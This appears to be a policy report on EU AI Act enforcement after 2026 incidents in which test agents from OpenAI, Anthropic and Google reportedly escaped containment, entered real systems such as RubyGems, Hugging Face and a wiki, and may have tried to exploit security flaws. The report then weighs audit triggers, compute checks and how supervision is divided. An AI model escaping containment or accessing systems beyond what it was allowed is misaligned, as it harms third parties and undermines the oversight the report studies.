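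Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) both say the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said it had not. The confirmation is more credible because Hennis attributes it to a named spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, while Euractiv relies on its own earlier coverage. Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it only after the story became public.

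Hennis also doubts that OpenAI had to report the wiki at all. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and the agents filled a dormant website with messages, which is hardly serious harm to property. He suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad for a company that had just promised to disclose more.

The RubyGems case is more serious, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report on it. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the registry stopped accepting new users for four days in mid-May and deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI says its agents used the site only for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

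The missing report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. A four-day suspension is reversible, so it probably wouldn't count as a serious disruption of infrastructure under the Act, even if a software registry is critical infrastructure. OpenAI also may not have known in May what its agents were doing. But if the researchers are right about the attempted attacks, OpenAI would find it harder to explain why it reported the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one.

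### From the first requests to the planned proceedings

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that it had sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. Some accounts give 24 August, which is possible.

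It is less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Cornelißen writes that the Commission didn't say, and that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. But Mondaq reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that developers of some of the world's most advanced models had received questions.

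The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On the day the RubyGems story appeared, Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could withdraw or recall models. A week later, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that she would bring leading developers together to discuss the pace of AI development. A spokesperson nevertheless rejected the idea that the EU needed new safeguards.

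On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel. Punto Informatico reports that she cited incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models. The meeting seems to have been a consultation, since Punto Informatico doesn't mention a qualified alert. At a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen then confirmed what the press called an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, which in practice meant requests for information.

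Sources give different dates for the Commission's questions to the two companies about the incidents, probably because there were two rounds. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, says October, and Punto Informatico also described a request about the incidents in October. Virkkunen told journalists during the Web Summit in Lisbon that specific questions had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She called these questions additional. Her date is firmer because it comes from the person responsible and refers to an event a few days earlier.

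In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which ones had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

In Lisbon, Virkkunen gave the reason for asking. She said the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves, and not only these two, sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

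The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The date comes from a single technology website, but it is consistent with the Commission's later statement that it was assessing both companies' answers.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement. A case against two American companies could still worsen relations with the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of using its technology laws against US firms.

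More than four months passed between the companies' disclosures and the reported plan for proceedings. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers until 2 August. But its officials knew about the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents by 31 July, and its specific questions came 14 weeks later, on 6 November. Even if the October contact was a formal request, the Commission took at least two months to ask about events the companies had already admitted.

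### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Two provisions support the companies. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer can therefore argue that its testing was exempt and that the model it tested was not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act.

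Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data. An agent's unplanned escape onto the internet happens in the real world, but it doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission bases its main argument on the model's lifecycle. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This follows its guidelines, which treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and everything the provider later develops from it as the same model. But the guidelines don't bind the courts.

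The text of the Act gives this reading some support. Providers may have to notify the Commission about a large training run months before they release the model, which would make little sense if nothing in the Act applied that early. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

Both points can be disputed. A duty to notify doesn't imply that every other duty starts at the same time. Lawmakers may have wanted the Commission to prepare for a model's release without supervising the laboratory. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but it doesn't by itself settle whether an unreleased prototype is such a model. A company could argue that it has to deal with risks from development only once it decides to release the model.

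A Commission official said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico published the official's comments in Italian.

The Act has no rule that a model enters its scope by escaping. The nearest provision covers foreign companies when people use their AI system's output in the EU, and it applies to systems, not models. The official's view would also weaken the case the Commission seems most interested in. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the duties began only when the agents escaped, a company couldn't easily have breached them by building a poor test environment beforehand. The duty to report the incident would be easier to enforce, since the company has to report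 after the escape.

The official's argument also requires that the incidents had an effect in the EU. In the autumn, the Commission was still asking whether they had affected organisations there. The wiki incident has an obvious European connection, but serious harm is harder to find in it than in the others.

Opponents of the Commission's reading can point to the Act's overall structure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the question as open.

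How strong each side is depends on what kind of model was involved:

| Status of the model during the test | Best argument for applying the Act | Best reply | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market, or from the same pre-training run as a model that is | The exemption covers only the period before release | A new version may differ enough to count as a new model | Commission, clearly |
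| Unreleased, but the developer plans to sell it | Some duties start before release, and systemic risks can come from development | The definition excludes prototypes | Uncertain |
| Built only for research and never released | Internal use that affects people's rights in the EU can count as placing on the market | Both exclusions fit exactly | Developer |

Investigators therefore first need to establish which models the agents ran on and whether those models, or close relatives of them, were already available in the EU. Most press accounts say only that the incidents happened during testing, but companies also test models already on sale. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU.

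OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code of Practice, which covers risk assessment during development. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping their commitments. This would avoid some of the dispute about scope, since the companies signed voluntarily. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act, so breaking it isn't automatically an offence, and a fine would still require the breach of a duty under the Act itself.

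Another problem is that all four episodes began before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied when the episodes began, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so a company could argue that there was no penalty in May or July. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a report that was still missing in September, or on false answers to its questions.

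It is also unclear what the Commission could order. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs, up to a recall, but that the Commission must give it the political backing, resources and expertise to use them. A recall, however, would not affect a model that was never on the market, and Pandit points out that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another. Pandit thinks regulators should spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. That would address the cause more directly than a recall, but it would also mean regulating a laboratory's tests, which the companies say the Act exempts.

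### What did compute data, evaluations and incident reports contribute?

Training compute helped the Commission only indirectly, by helping to identify which models have extra duties and therefore which incidents their providers must report. The Commission couldn't have used it to foresee these particular failures. If two companies each trained a model with 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and one tested its model in a sealed environment while the other mistakenly left an internet connection open, their compute declarations would be identical.

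An early notification of a model's training compute could still have been useful if it had prompted the AI Office to ask, well before anything went wrong, how the developer planned to contain the model during tests. There is no public record of whether the Office did this for the models involved.

Several of the incidents happened during evaluations, which revealed something important about how agents behave, but only by accident. In Anthropic's case, according to KultureGeek, a configuration error at its testing partner Irregular gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. An outside evaluator can make a test more independent but can also add a new place where containment can fail. The Commission therefore has good reason to examine evaluators' security as well as their independence, and Virkkunen's remarks to the scientific panel suggest that she is aware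 of the problem.

The Commission's own testing capacity came too late to help, because ENISA received its frontier models only in September, after the break-ins and the first requests for information. Its tests may show what these models can do now, but they can't reconstruct what an earlier model did in July. The Commission needs logs for that, both from the developers and from the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

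Incident reports contributed the most to the EU's response, but they also had the most obvious failures. The Commission knew about the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases before its enforcement powers began because the companies had disclosed them. But it learned about other cases from the press and had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been. Officials could have counted the incidents themselves if every relevant event had produced a report with a clear location.

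The definition of a serious incident is part of the problem, because it leaves companies to judge borderline cases. Hennis notes that the Code uses a wider category for internal purposes, which includes near misses. A near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, even when no incident report is required. A company may therefore hold records of many events that would help the Commission see a pattern, and the Commission can request those records.

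A clearer definition wouldn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and outside researchers exposed what had happened at RubyGems. The Code suggests that developers monitor public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, which might have uncovered the messages on the wiki and the activity on RubyGems.

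In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework for faster incident reporting. The Commission says it is in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their control techniques. Faster reporting will help with incidents that developers know about. To learn of others, the Commission will depend on better monitoring by developers or on reports from victims.

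## Which signals should start an audit of a training run?

Any credible sign of trouble should be enough for the AI Office to ask a developer about a training run, but a single sign should rarely lead to stronger measures. Many signs will be false alarms, and an unnecessary letter disrupts a developer's work far less than an unnecessary pause in training.

The AI Act doesn't oblige the Commission to open a review after any particular event. Even after a qualified alert, the Commission can decide to do nothing.

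### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger, such as a report of a serious incident, always starts a review. With a discretionary trigger, such as an anonymous tip, officials first judge whether the information deserves a review.

Automatic triggers prevent delay. Anthropic and OpenAI told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to officials quoted by Reuters, but the Commission did not send specific questions until the autumn. An automatic rule would have required it to ask in early August, when its powers began. Such a rule could also reduce political pressure. If officials have to open a review after every serious incident, whichever company reports it, the Trump administration will find it harder to argue that the EU targets American firms.

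Developers can work around an automatic trigger they know in advance. If a full audit started at exactly 10^26 FLOP, some developers would stop at 9.9 × 10^25. Automatic reviews also take up staff time even when officials can see at once that nothing is wrong. They work best for events that are easy to establish and hard to avoid, and they should begin with a small step rather than a full audit.

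### The candidates compared

The last column is a suggestion and would go beyond current law.

| Signal | Earliest moment | Likely false alarms | What the Commission can do now | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute passes a set level | Before training, in the developer's estimate | Large but unremarkable models | Ask questions | Automatic |
| Missing or late notification | Two weeks after the developer knew | Disputes about when it knew; models not meant for the EU | Ask questions, designate the model, impose a fine | Automatic |
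| Compute estimates that don't match | With the notification | Ordinary estimation errors | Ask questions | Automatic above a twofold gap |
| Capabilities well above the developer's prediction | First test during training | Better training methods, poor forecasting | Ask questions, if it has the prediction | Discretionary |
| Evaluation reaches a risk tier | First test during training | Cautious tiers, unrealistic tests | Ask questions; evaluate the model if the risk is systemic | Discretionary |
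| Serious incident | During testing | Harm that the model didn't cause | Ask questions; evaluate the model if the risk is systemic | Automatic |
| Cluster of near misses | During testing | Chance, careful record-keeping | Ask questions, if it hears of them | Discretionary |
| Security breach | During training | Attacks that never reached the model | Ask questions; evaluate the model if the risk is systemic | Automatic if someone stole or altered the model |
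| Whistleblower report | During planning | Misunderstandings, grudges | Ask questions; evaluate the model if the report is detailed and the risk is systemic | Discretionary |
| Qualified alert | Once the scientific panel has concrete facts | Tests that don't reflect real use | Ask questions, evaluate the model | Automatic |

Several of these signals can appear before a model's release, but it is disputed whether the Act applies that early. If its rules don't cover testing, the Commission would lose much of the benefit of the earliest signals.

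**A compute level** is the easiest trigger to apply, but it gives the least information about what is wrong. Belfield suggests using one to prompt an audit or another risk assessment before training starts. The workload depends on how many runs pass the level. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If each provider carried out two large runs a year and every audit took one person a full year (an invented figure), the AI Office would need 10 to 30 auditors. With 200 runs, it would need 200 auditors, more than the 160 staff that the campaign group Pour Demain recommends for all supervision of general-purpose models. Crossing 10^25 FLOP should therefore start only a check of the notification, which an official could do in an afternoon.

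**A missing notification** is strong evidence, but officials have to check for it. The Office could do this by comparing the notifications it receives with new models that outside researchers estimate to be above the threshold. A late notification is easier to spot, because the date on a chip contract may show that the developer knew months earlier that its model would cross the threshold.

**Estimates that don't match** should prompt questions when they differ by more than a factor of two, the largest gap Erben and colleagues expect between honestly reported figures. Matching estimates are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Erben and colleagues warn, a developer could escape a check of cloud records by splitting its run between several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it.

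**Incidents and near misses** at one company may oblige a competitor to check its own precautions. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks if incidents or near misses with their own or similar models suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could then ask both companies what they found.

Deciding when near misses form a cluster is harder. Suppose each of 15 developers has an average of two containment near misses a month, and the numbers vary only by chance. If the Office reviewed every developer that had five or more in a month, it would get about nine false alarms a year. With a threshold of seven, it would get about one. A simple count would also make developers that keep careful records more likely to be reviewed. What the events have in common matters more, so three agents escaping through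 the same flaw should prompt a review sooner than seven unrelated mistakes.

**A security breach** can make earlier test results unreliable. If an intruder could have altered the training data or the weights, the developer no longer knows whether the model it tested is the one it has now. An audit would then need to determine which saved copies date from before the breach.

**A whistleblower** can give the earliest warning, for instance by reporting a plan to leave a second cluster out of the compute declaration. An automatic response would be dangerous, because if a letter always followed a tip within a week, the company could work out that somebody had talked. Officials therefore need the freedom to wait or to include the question in a routine request.

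A qualified alert should always start a review, because the panel has already examined the facts and given its reasons. The Commission could still decide not to act, but it would have to explain why.

### Risk tiers in the developers' own frameworks

Many developers already have their own triggers. The frameworks that signatories of the Code use in 2026 must divide risks into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would require. The lighter tests that signatories run during development can show when a model reaches a tier.

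A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation. If a developer notifies the Commission on the first day of a 60-day run, the framework could arrive around day 35. The Office would then know which test results the company considers alarming while there was still time to ask about them.

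METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a sample framework with the same main elements, including safety margins. With a safety margin, a company starts its response at a score slightly below the tier. For example, a company might set a tier at 50% success on a set of 100 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would score below 50 about 46% of the time, and the company would miss it. If the company started its response at 40, the chance of missing the model would fall to about 2%, but the company would also have to review more models that are still well below the tier.

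Reaching a tier doesn't always stop a developer from going ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes one developer's framework as saying that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The institute takes this to mean that a bad result may not automatically lead to a pause. It found no public safety framework for several other companies.

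These tiers should not automatically trigger an official audit. Each company sets its own tiers, so the strictest companies would face the most audits, and the others would have a reason to raise their tiers or test less often. The Office should be free to ask about a tier that a model has reached or is approaching, but an automatic trigger should use the same test for every developer.

### Can a developer predict its own model?

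A developer that understands its model should be able to predict roughly how it will perform in new tests. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests testing this ability. The developer first supplies its own test results. The regulator then prepares new tasks of the same kind and describes them to the developer. Without running the model, the developer has to predict whether it will succeed at each task. Finally, somebody runs the tasks and compares the results with the predictions.

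Chan describes this procedure for a licensing system in which developers need approval before release. Erben and colleagues mention it as a way to check a developer's understanding before full training begins. The developer would have to base its predictions on smaller models, and the regulator could check them against the first saved copies of the large model.

A developer can predict a model's results accurately without understanding the model. If the model solves only 20 of 200 tasks, a developer that predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time. Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, which would miss this case. Chan's other suggestion, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute, solves this problem. If the control group scores 90% and the developer 91%, the developer's detailed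 knowledge has added almost nothing.

A model that turns out stronger than predicted is more worrying than one that turns out weaker. But if the regulator penalised only underestimates, developers would start predicting high to avoid penalties. Chan proposes judging the developer's reasoning as well as its figures, and looking for developers that repeatedly overestimate.

A model may be more capable than its developer predicted because the developer found a better training method, forecast poorly or used more compute than it declared. The last possibility means a regulator can use the prediction to check declared compute as well as safety, but a surprising result alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Chan acknowledges that nobody may be able to predict these results well. The check would then flag almost every developer, and the regulator would learn nothing about any one of them.

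*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a stricter proposal in an online forum, suggests that developers might have to pass a prediction test at regular points during training before they could continue. The requirement would give them a strong reason to study their models, but if good predictions proved impossible, it would stop all large runs, including harmless ones.

Developers don't have to file predictions of test results routinely, but the Office already receives one kind of forecast. Signatories of the Code must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. If a company estimated late 2028 and its model exceeded that tier in March 2027, the Office would have an obvious reason to ask why the estimate was wrong. However, the Code allows ranges and probabilities, so a company could avoid that question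 by estimating "between 2027 and 2031".

### Why one signal is rarely enough

Even a fairly accurate signal produces many false alarms if most developers are honest. In an invented example, developers have declared too little compute for 4 of 40 training runs. The first signal flags 80% of the misdeclared runs and 10% of the 36 honest ones. A second, independent signal flags 50% of the misdeclared runs and 5% of the honest ones.

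| What the Office requires | Misdeclared runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both signals | 1.6 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Either signal | 3.6 | 5.2 | 41% |

The fractions are averages over many such groups of runs. If the Office acts on the first signal alone, it is wrong slightly more often than it is right. If it waits for both signals, it is right 90% of the time but finds only 40% of the misdeclared runs. These results depend on how common false declarations are, which nobody knows. If only 1 of the 40 runs were misdeclared, the first signal would be correct just 17% of the time.

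The Office can use different rules for different steps. It could send questions after either signal and use the answers as further evidence. Suppose 90% of the honest developers it questioned could explain the discrepancy from their engineering records, and 25% of the dishonest ones gave a convincing false explanation. The Office would send about nine letters, and about three cases would remain unexplained. About 84% of those cases would be misdeclared runs, and they would make up 68% of all misdeclared runs.

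In this example, asking developers for an explanation early and escalating later finds more misdeclared runs than waiting for two signals, with almost as few mistakes. This approach works only if developers keep records good enough to clear themselves and the Office has staff who can recognise a bad explanation.

### When are two signals independent?

Two signals are independent if an innocent cause of one doesn't make the other more likely. The 90% in the table depends on this condition. If half of the honest runs that set off the first signal also set off the second, 1.8 false alarms would remain alongside the 1.6 real cases. Only 47% of the flags would be correct, the same as with the first signal alone, and the Office would find half as many misdeclared runs as it would with that signal alone.

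A developer with an unusually efficient training method could easily produce a model that is stronger than its declared compute suggests and stronger than the developer predicted. The same innocent improvement would explain both signals, even though they look like separate pieces of evidence. Billing records from a cloud company would be a better second signal, because efficient training doesn't make a bill larger.

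Compute, evaluations and incidents can complement each other because they come from different sources and provide different information. Compute suggests how capable a model might be, an evaluation tests what it can do, and an incident may show that the developer failed to control it. Frontier models trained with high compute usually also score high on hacking tasks, so finding both is no sign of misconduct. If an agent running on such a model then escapes from its test environment, the Office has a much better reason to examine how the developer contains it.

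Evidence from outside the company is especially valuable. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) explains why with a mathematical model of an AI seller, its business customer and a regulator. In the model, the seller makes its product only as easy to inspect as the rules require. Its spending on preventing harm then depends on how likely somebody is to obtain evidence against it and on the size of the penalty.

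In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing. It falls to 37% when customers find it hard to switch to another seller and there are no independent audits. Easier switching reduces it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. With the numbers chosen for this example, the audits would have been enough without easier switching.

The zero result comes from those chosen numbers and is not a forecast for real companies. The model also covers harm from products in use, not false compute declarations. Its logic still applies to a developer that controls the records an auditor relies on. Such a developer has less reason to fear an audit than one whose cloud company, customers or employees can contradict it.

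### From questions to a pause

The heavier the step, the more evidence the Office should need before taking it. The minimum signals below are suggestions.

| Step | Minimum signal | Does current law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and documents | One credible signal | Yes, under Article 91 |
| Preservation of logs and saved copies of the model | One credible signal, if evidence could disappear | No express power to order it |
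| Evaluation | A signal that the answers don't explain, or a qualified alert | Yes, under Article 92, if its conditions are met |
| Pause in training | Two independent signals of serious danger | No |

**Questions** are the normal beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic had not got past this stage in early December 2026, according to Bloomberg.

While a training run is in progress, a provider's answer to a single request may be out of date within days. The European Commission already has rules for receiving information from providers in real time through an API, and the AI Office could use them to follow a cluster's utilisation from day to day. These rules cover only how the provider transmits the data, so the Commission would need to base the request itself on Article 91.

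**Preservation** should come early because evidence can be lost and storing it is cheap. Developers may delete checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training, to free up storage. Twelve checkpoints of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, one every five days, would take up 9.6 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The copies needed to resume training from a checkpoint are several times larger, but storing them would still cost little compared with the run.

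The implementing regulation gives the Commission no general power to order a developer to preserve logs or checkpoints. The Commission could request existing logs under Article 91, and a developer that destroyed them after receiving the request would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. Checkpoints are harder to fit into that article, which covers documents and information. The Commission might try to order preservation as an interim measure, since the regulation doesn't limit these measures to keeping a model off the market. But interim measures require an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, which is far too strict a test for an order to keep a few files. A new rule could require any developer that receives an information request about a training run to keep the relevant records until the Commission closes the matter.

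The Office should use **an evaluation** to answer the question that remains after the first two steps. If the signal was a mismatch in compute, the Office mainly needs logs, and hacking tests would help little. If the signal was a risk tier or an incident, the Office could test the latest checkpoint and compare it with an earlier one to see how fast the relevant ability is growing.

Pausing a training run would require new legislation, because the Commission can keep a model off the market but can't order a developer to stop training it. Belfield proposes that authorities halt runs that developers failed to report. Chan lists one possible response to poor predictions as blocking further training until the developer meets set conditions.

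At one dollar per chip-hour, idling a 20,000-chip cluster for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million. If the Office paused every run that the first signal flagged in the example, honest developers would lose about $24 million in total. If it required both signals, they would lose about $1.2 million. A missing notification alone is a poor reason for a long pause, because the developer could supply the missing information while training continued. A pause makes more sense when a model is already escaping its test environment and further training could make it more dangerous. Any new law should limit pauses to a short period, perhaps two weeks, after which training could resume unless the Commission renewed the order with new reasons.

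The triggers would also need some new rules. Lawmakers would have to create general duties to report near misses and to file predictions before training, although the Office could ask individual developers for both where it needs them to check compliance. Lawmakers would also have to let the Commission demand records directly from cloud companies, which Article 91 doesn't allow.

### Random audits

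Every trigger misses runs that produce no visible signal. If the Office also audited some runs at random, it would cover those too. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar approach for compute declarations, with spot checks of models supposedly well below the threshold.

Random audits find fewer problems than the same number of audits of flagged runs. If the Office randomly audited 4 of the 40 runs in the example, and audits caught every false declaration in the runs they covered, it would find 0.4 misdeclared runs on average and have a 36% chance of finding at least one. Auditing four runs flagged by the first signal would find about 1.9 on average.

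Random audits are useful mainly because a developer can't avoid them by learning which signals the AI Office watches. If the chance of an audit were 10% each year, a developer that carried out one run a year would have a 41% chance of at least one audit in five years, the normal time limit for a fine. Random audits also help protect whistleblowers, since a company that receives an audit letter can't assume that somebody reported it.

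Random audits would also show how common false declarations are, which the Office needs to know to judge its other signals. A reliable estimate would take many audits, because if 10% of runs were misdeclared, the Office would still have a 28% chance of finding none in 12 random audits.

Belfield describes a way to sample chips instead of whole runs. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is calculating. If a developer were secretly using 1,000 of 20,000 chips, challenging 60 at random would give the auditor about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. Faulty chips would cause false alarms. The EU also has no power to impose such checks on data centres abroad, where most large runs take place.

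The Commission could probably request documents at random under current law, because Article 91 doesn't require suspicion. It would have to show that the documents were necessary for checking compliance, and it should publish its selection method so that no company could call the choice arbitrary. Random demands for a model's weights would be much harder to justify. The Commission could sensibly start by checking the compute records of a few randomly chosen runs each year and investigate further only if the figures are inconsistent.

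## How should the work be divided between the Commission and national authorities?

For now, national authorities should collect information in their own countries, and the Commission's AI Office should test models and decide what to do about them. Current law is close to this for models, because only the Commission can enforce model providers' duties. Since August 2026, the Office has also been the only supervisor of many AI systems built by model developers. A separate EU agency would be less exposed to political pressure, but lawmakers would need years to set one up.

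### Systems that moved to the AI Office

Under the original AI Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The July 2026 amendment to Article 75, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the Office exclusive competence, so a national authority can't open its own case against such a provider. The amended rule also covers systems and models from different companies in the same group, and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

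The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Office's exclusive competence started on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The Commission's original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, aimed to centralise oversight of many AI systems. The adopted text leaves oversight of several groups of systems to national authorities. The table shows how the adopted text applies to some invented examples.

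| AI system | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office | Same company developed both |
| Agent that a German company builds on an American model | National authority | Different companies |
| Developer's own diagnostic software, sold as a medical device | National authority | EU product law covers it |
| Developer's own system for controlling a power grid | National authority | Critical infrastructure |
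| Bank's own credit-scoring system, built on its own model | National financial supervisor | Financial institution |
| Developer's own tool for helping judges assess evidence | National authority | Administration of justice |
| AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office | Platform rule, whoever built the model |

Systems that police and border authorities provide also stay under national supervision.

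These exceptions apply to the rule on systems that share a developer with their model, but not to the rule on very large platforms. If an online marketplace with 50 million users built a bank's credit-scoring system into its checkout, the law, read literally, would make the AI Office supervise the bank's system, even though another article gives that job to financial supervisors. The European Parliament and Council may not have intended this, and the Commission could settle which authority acts with a sentence in its guidelines.

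Responsibility can also be split for a single product. If a city council uses a developer's chatbot, the Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the council. If the chatbot gives residents harmful advice, the two supervisors may have to work out together whether the developer's design or the council's settings caused it.

### How national authorities can ask for help

A national authority that needs the AI Office or the Commission to act has three routes, with different conditions and deadlines.

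| What the authority wants | Condition | Deadline for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model behind a high-risk system (Article 75(3)) | It can't finish its investigation without the information and has made all appropriate efforts to get it | 30 days |
| Action on an AI system that the Office supervises (Article 75(2a)) | It has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement | Four months |
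| Use of the Commission's powers over a model (Article 88(2)) | This is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work | None |

The 30-day rule is the most useful one for an authority that supervises a product built on someone else's model. The Office must enforce access to the information and pass on what it considers relevant. But the rule covers only high-risk systems, so it will matter little before the duties for those systems start in December 2027.

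The four-month rule sets a deadline for the Office to announce whether it will use its powers, but not for the outcome, so a case can take longer than four months. Suppose the Portuguese authority asks on 1 April 2027 for action on an agent that an American developer built on its own model. The Office has until 1 August to answer, and the investigation could then take a year. If a German company had built the agent instead, the Portuguese authority could investigate it directly. Once it found a breach, it could give the company at most 15 working days to fix it.

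The amendment also sets two tests for such a request. Article 75 requires well-founded and sufficient reasons, while Article 75a requires only "reason to suspect" a breach. Only Article 75 gives the authority a right to an answer within four months, so an authority with thin evidence can alert the Office, but the Office has no deadline to reply.

The Commission can also review national decisions. If a national authority restricts an unsafe system and the problem goes beyond its borders, it tells the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it was, every member state has to restrict the system too.

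The Commission and national authorities can also propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries. The AI Office helps coordinate these investigations.

### Inspections on national territory

The AI Office has its own right to enter the EU premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises, but it may need help from national authorities to exercise that right. Before an inspection, it must inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based.

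If the company refuses entry, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. The Office can't force its way in. The national authority must help, with the police if necessary, and some countries require a judge's approval first. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a legal scholar's distinction between compulsion, which the Commission can exercise through fines, and physical coercion, which it must leave to national authorities.

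The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf. This makes sense when the records are in a language that few of the Office's specialists read. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist. Before the Office bans or withdraws a system, it must notify the authority of each market concerned.

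The Commission has no express right to enter a model provider's premises, and help from national authorities can't make up for that. The amendment requires them to assist the Office in "the exercise of its powers", so their duty to assist applies only to powers the Office already has. The Office's new power to order a company to retain data covers only AI systems, not a model's training records.

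### Three possible arrangements

The table compares three ways to organise the monitoring of compute, evaluations and incident reports. The current system is closest to the shared arrangement, though it matches none of the three exactly.

| | All in the AI Office | Shared | Separate EU agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects compute data? | AI Office, from providers and data centres | AI Office from providers, national bodies from data centres | Agency |
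| Who collects incident reports? | AI Office | National bodies, which forward them; AI Office from model providers | Agency |
| Who tests models? | AI Office and its contractors | AI Office, with national experts | Agency |
| Who decides? | Commission | Commission on models, national bodies on most systems | Agency where the law sets firm criteria, Commission elsewhere |
| Who pays? | EU budget | EU and national budgets | EU budget, possibly with fees from providers |

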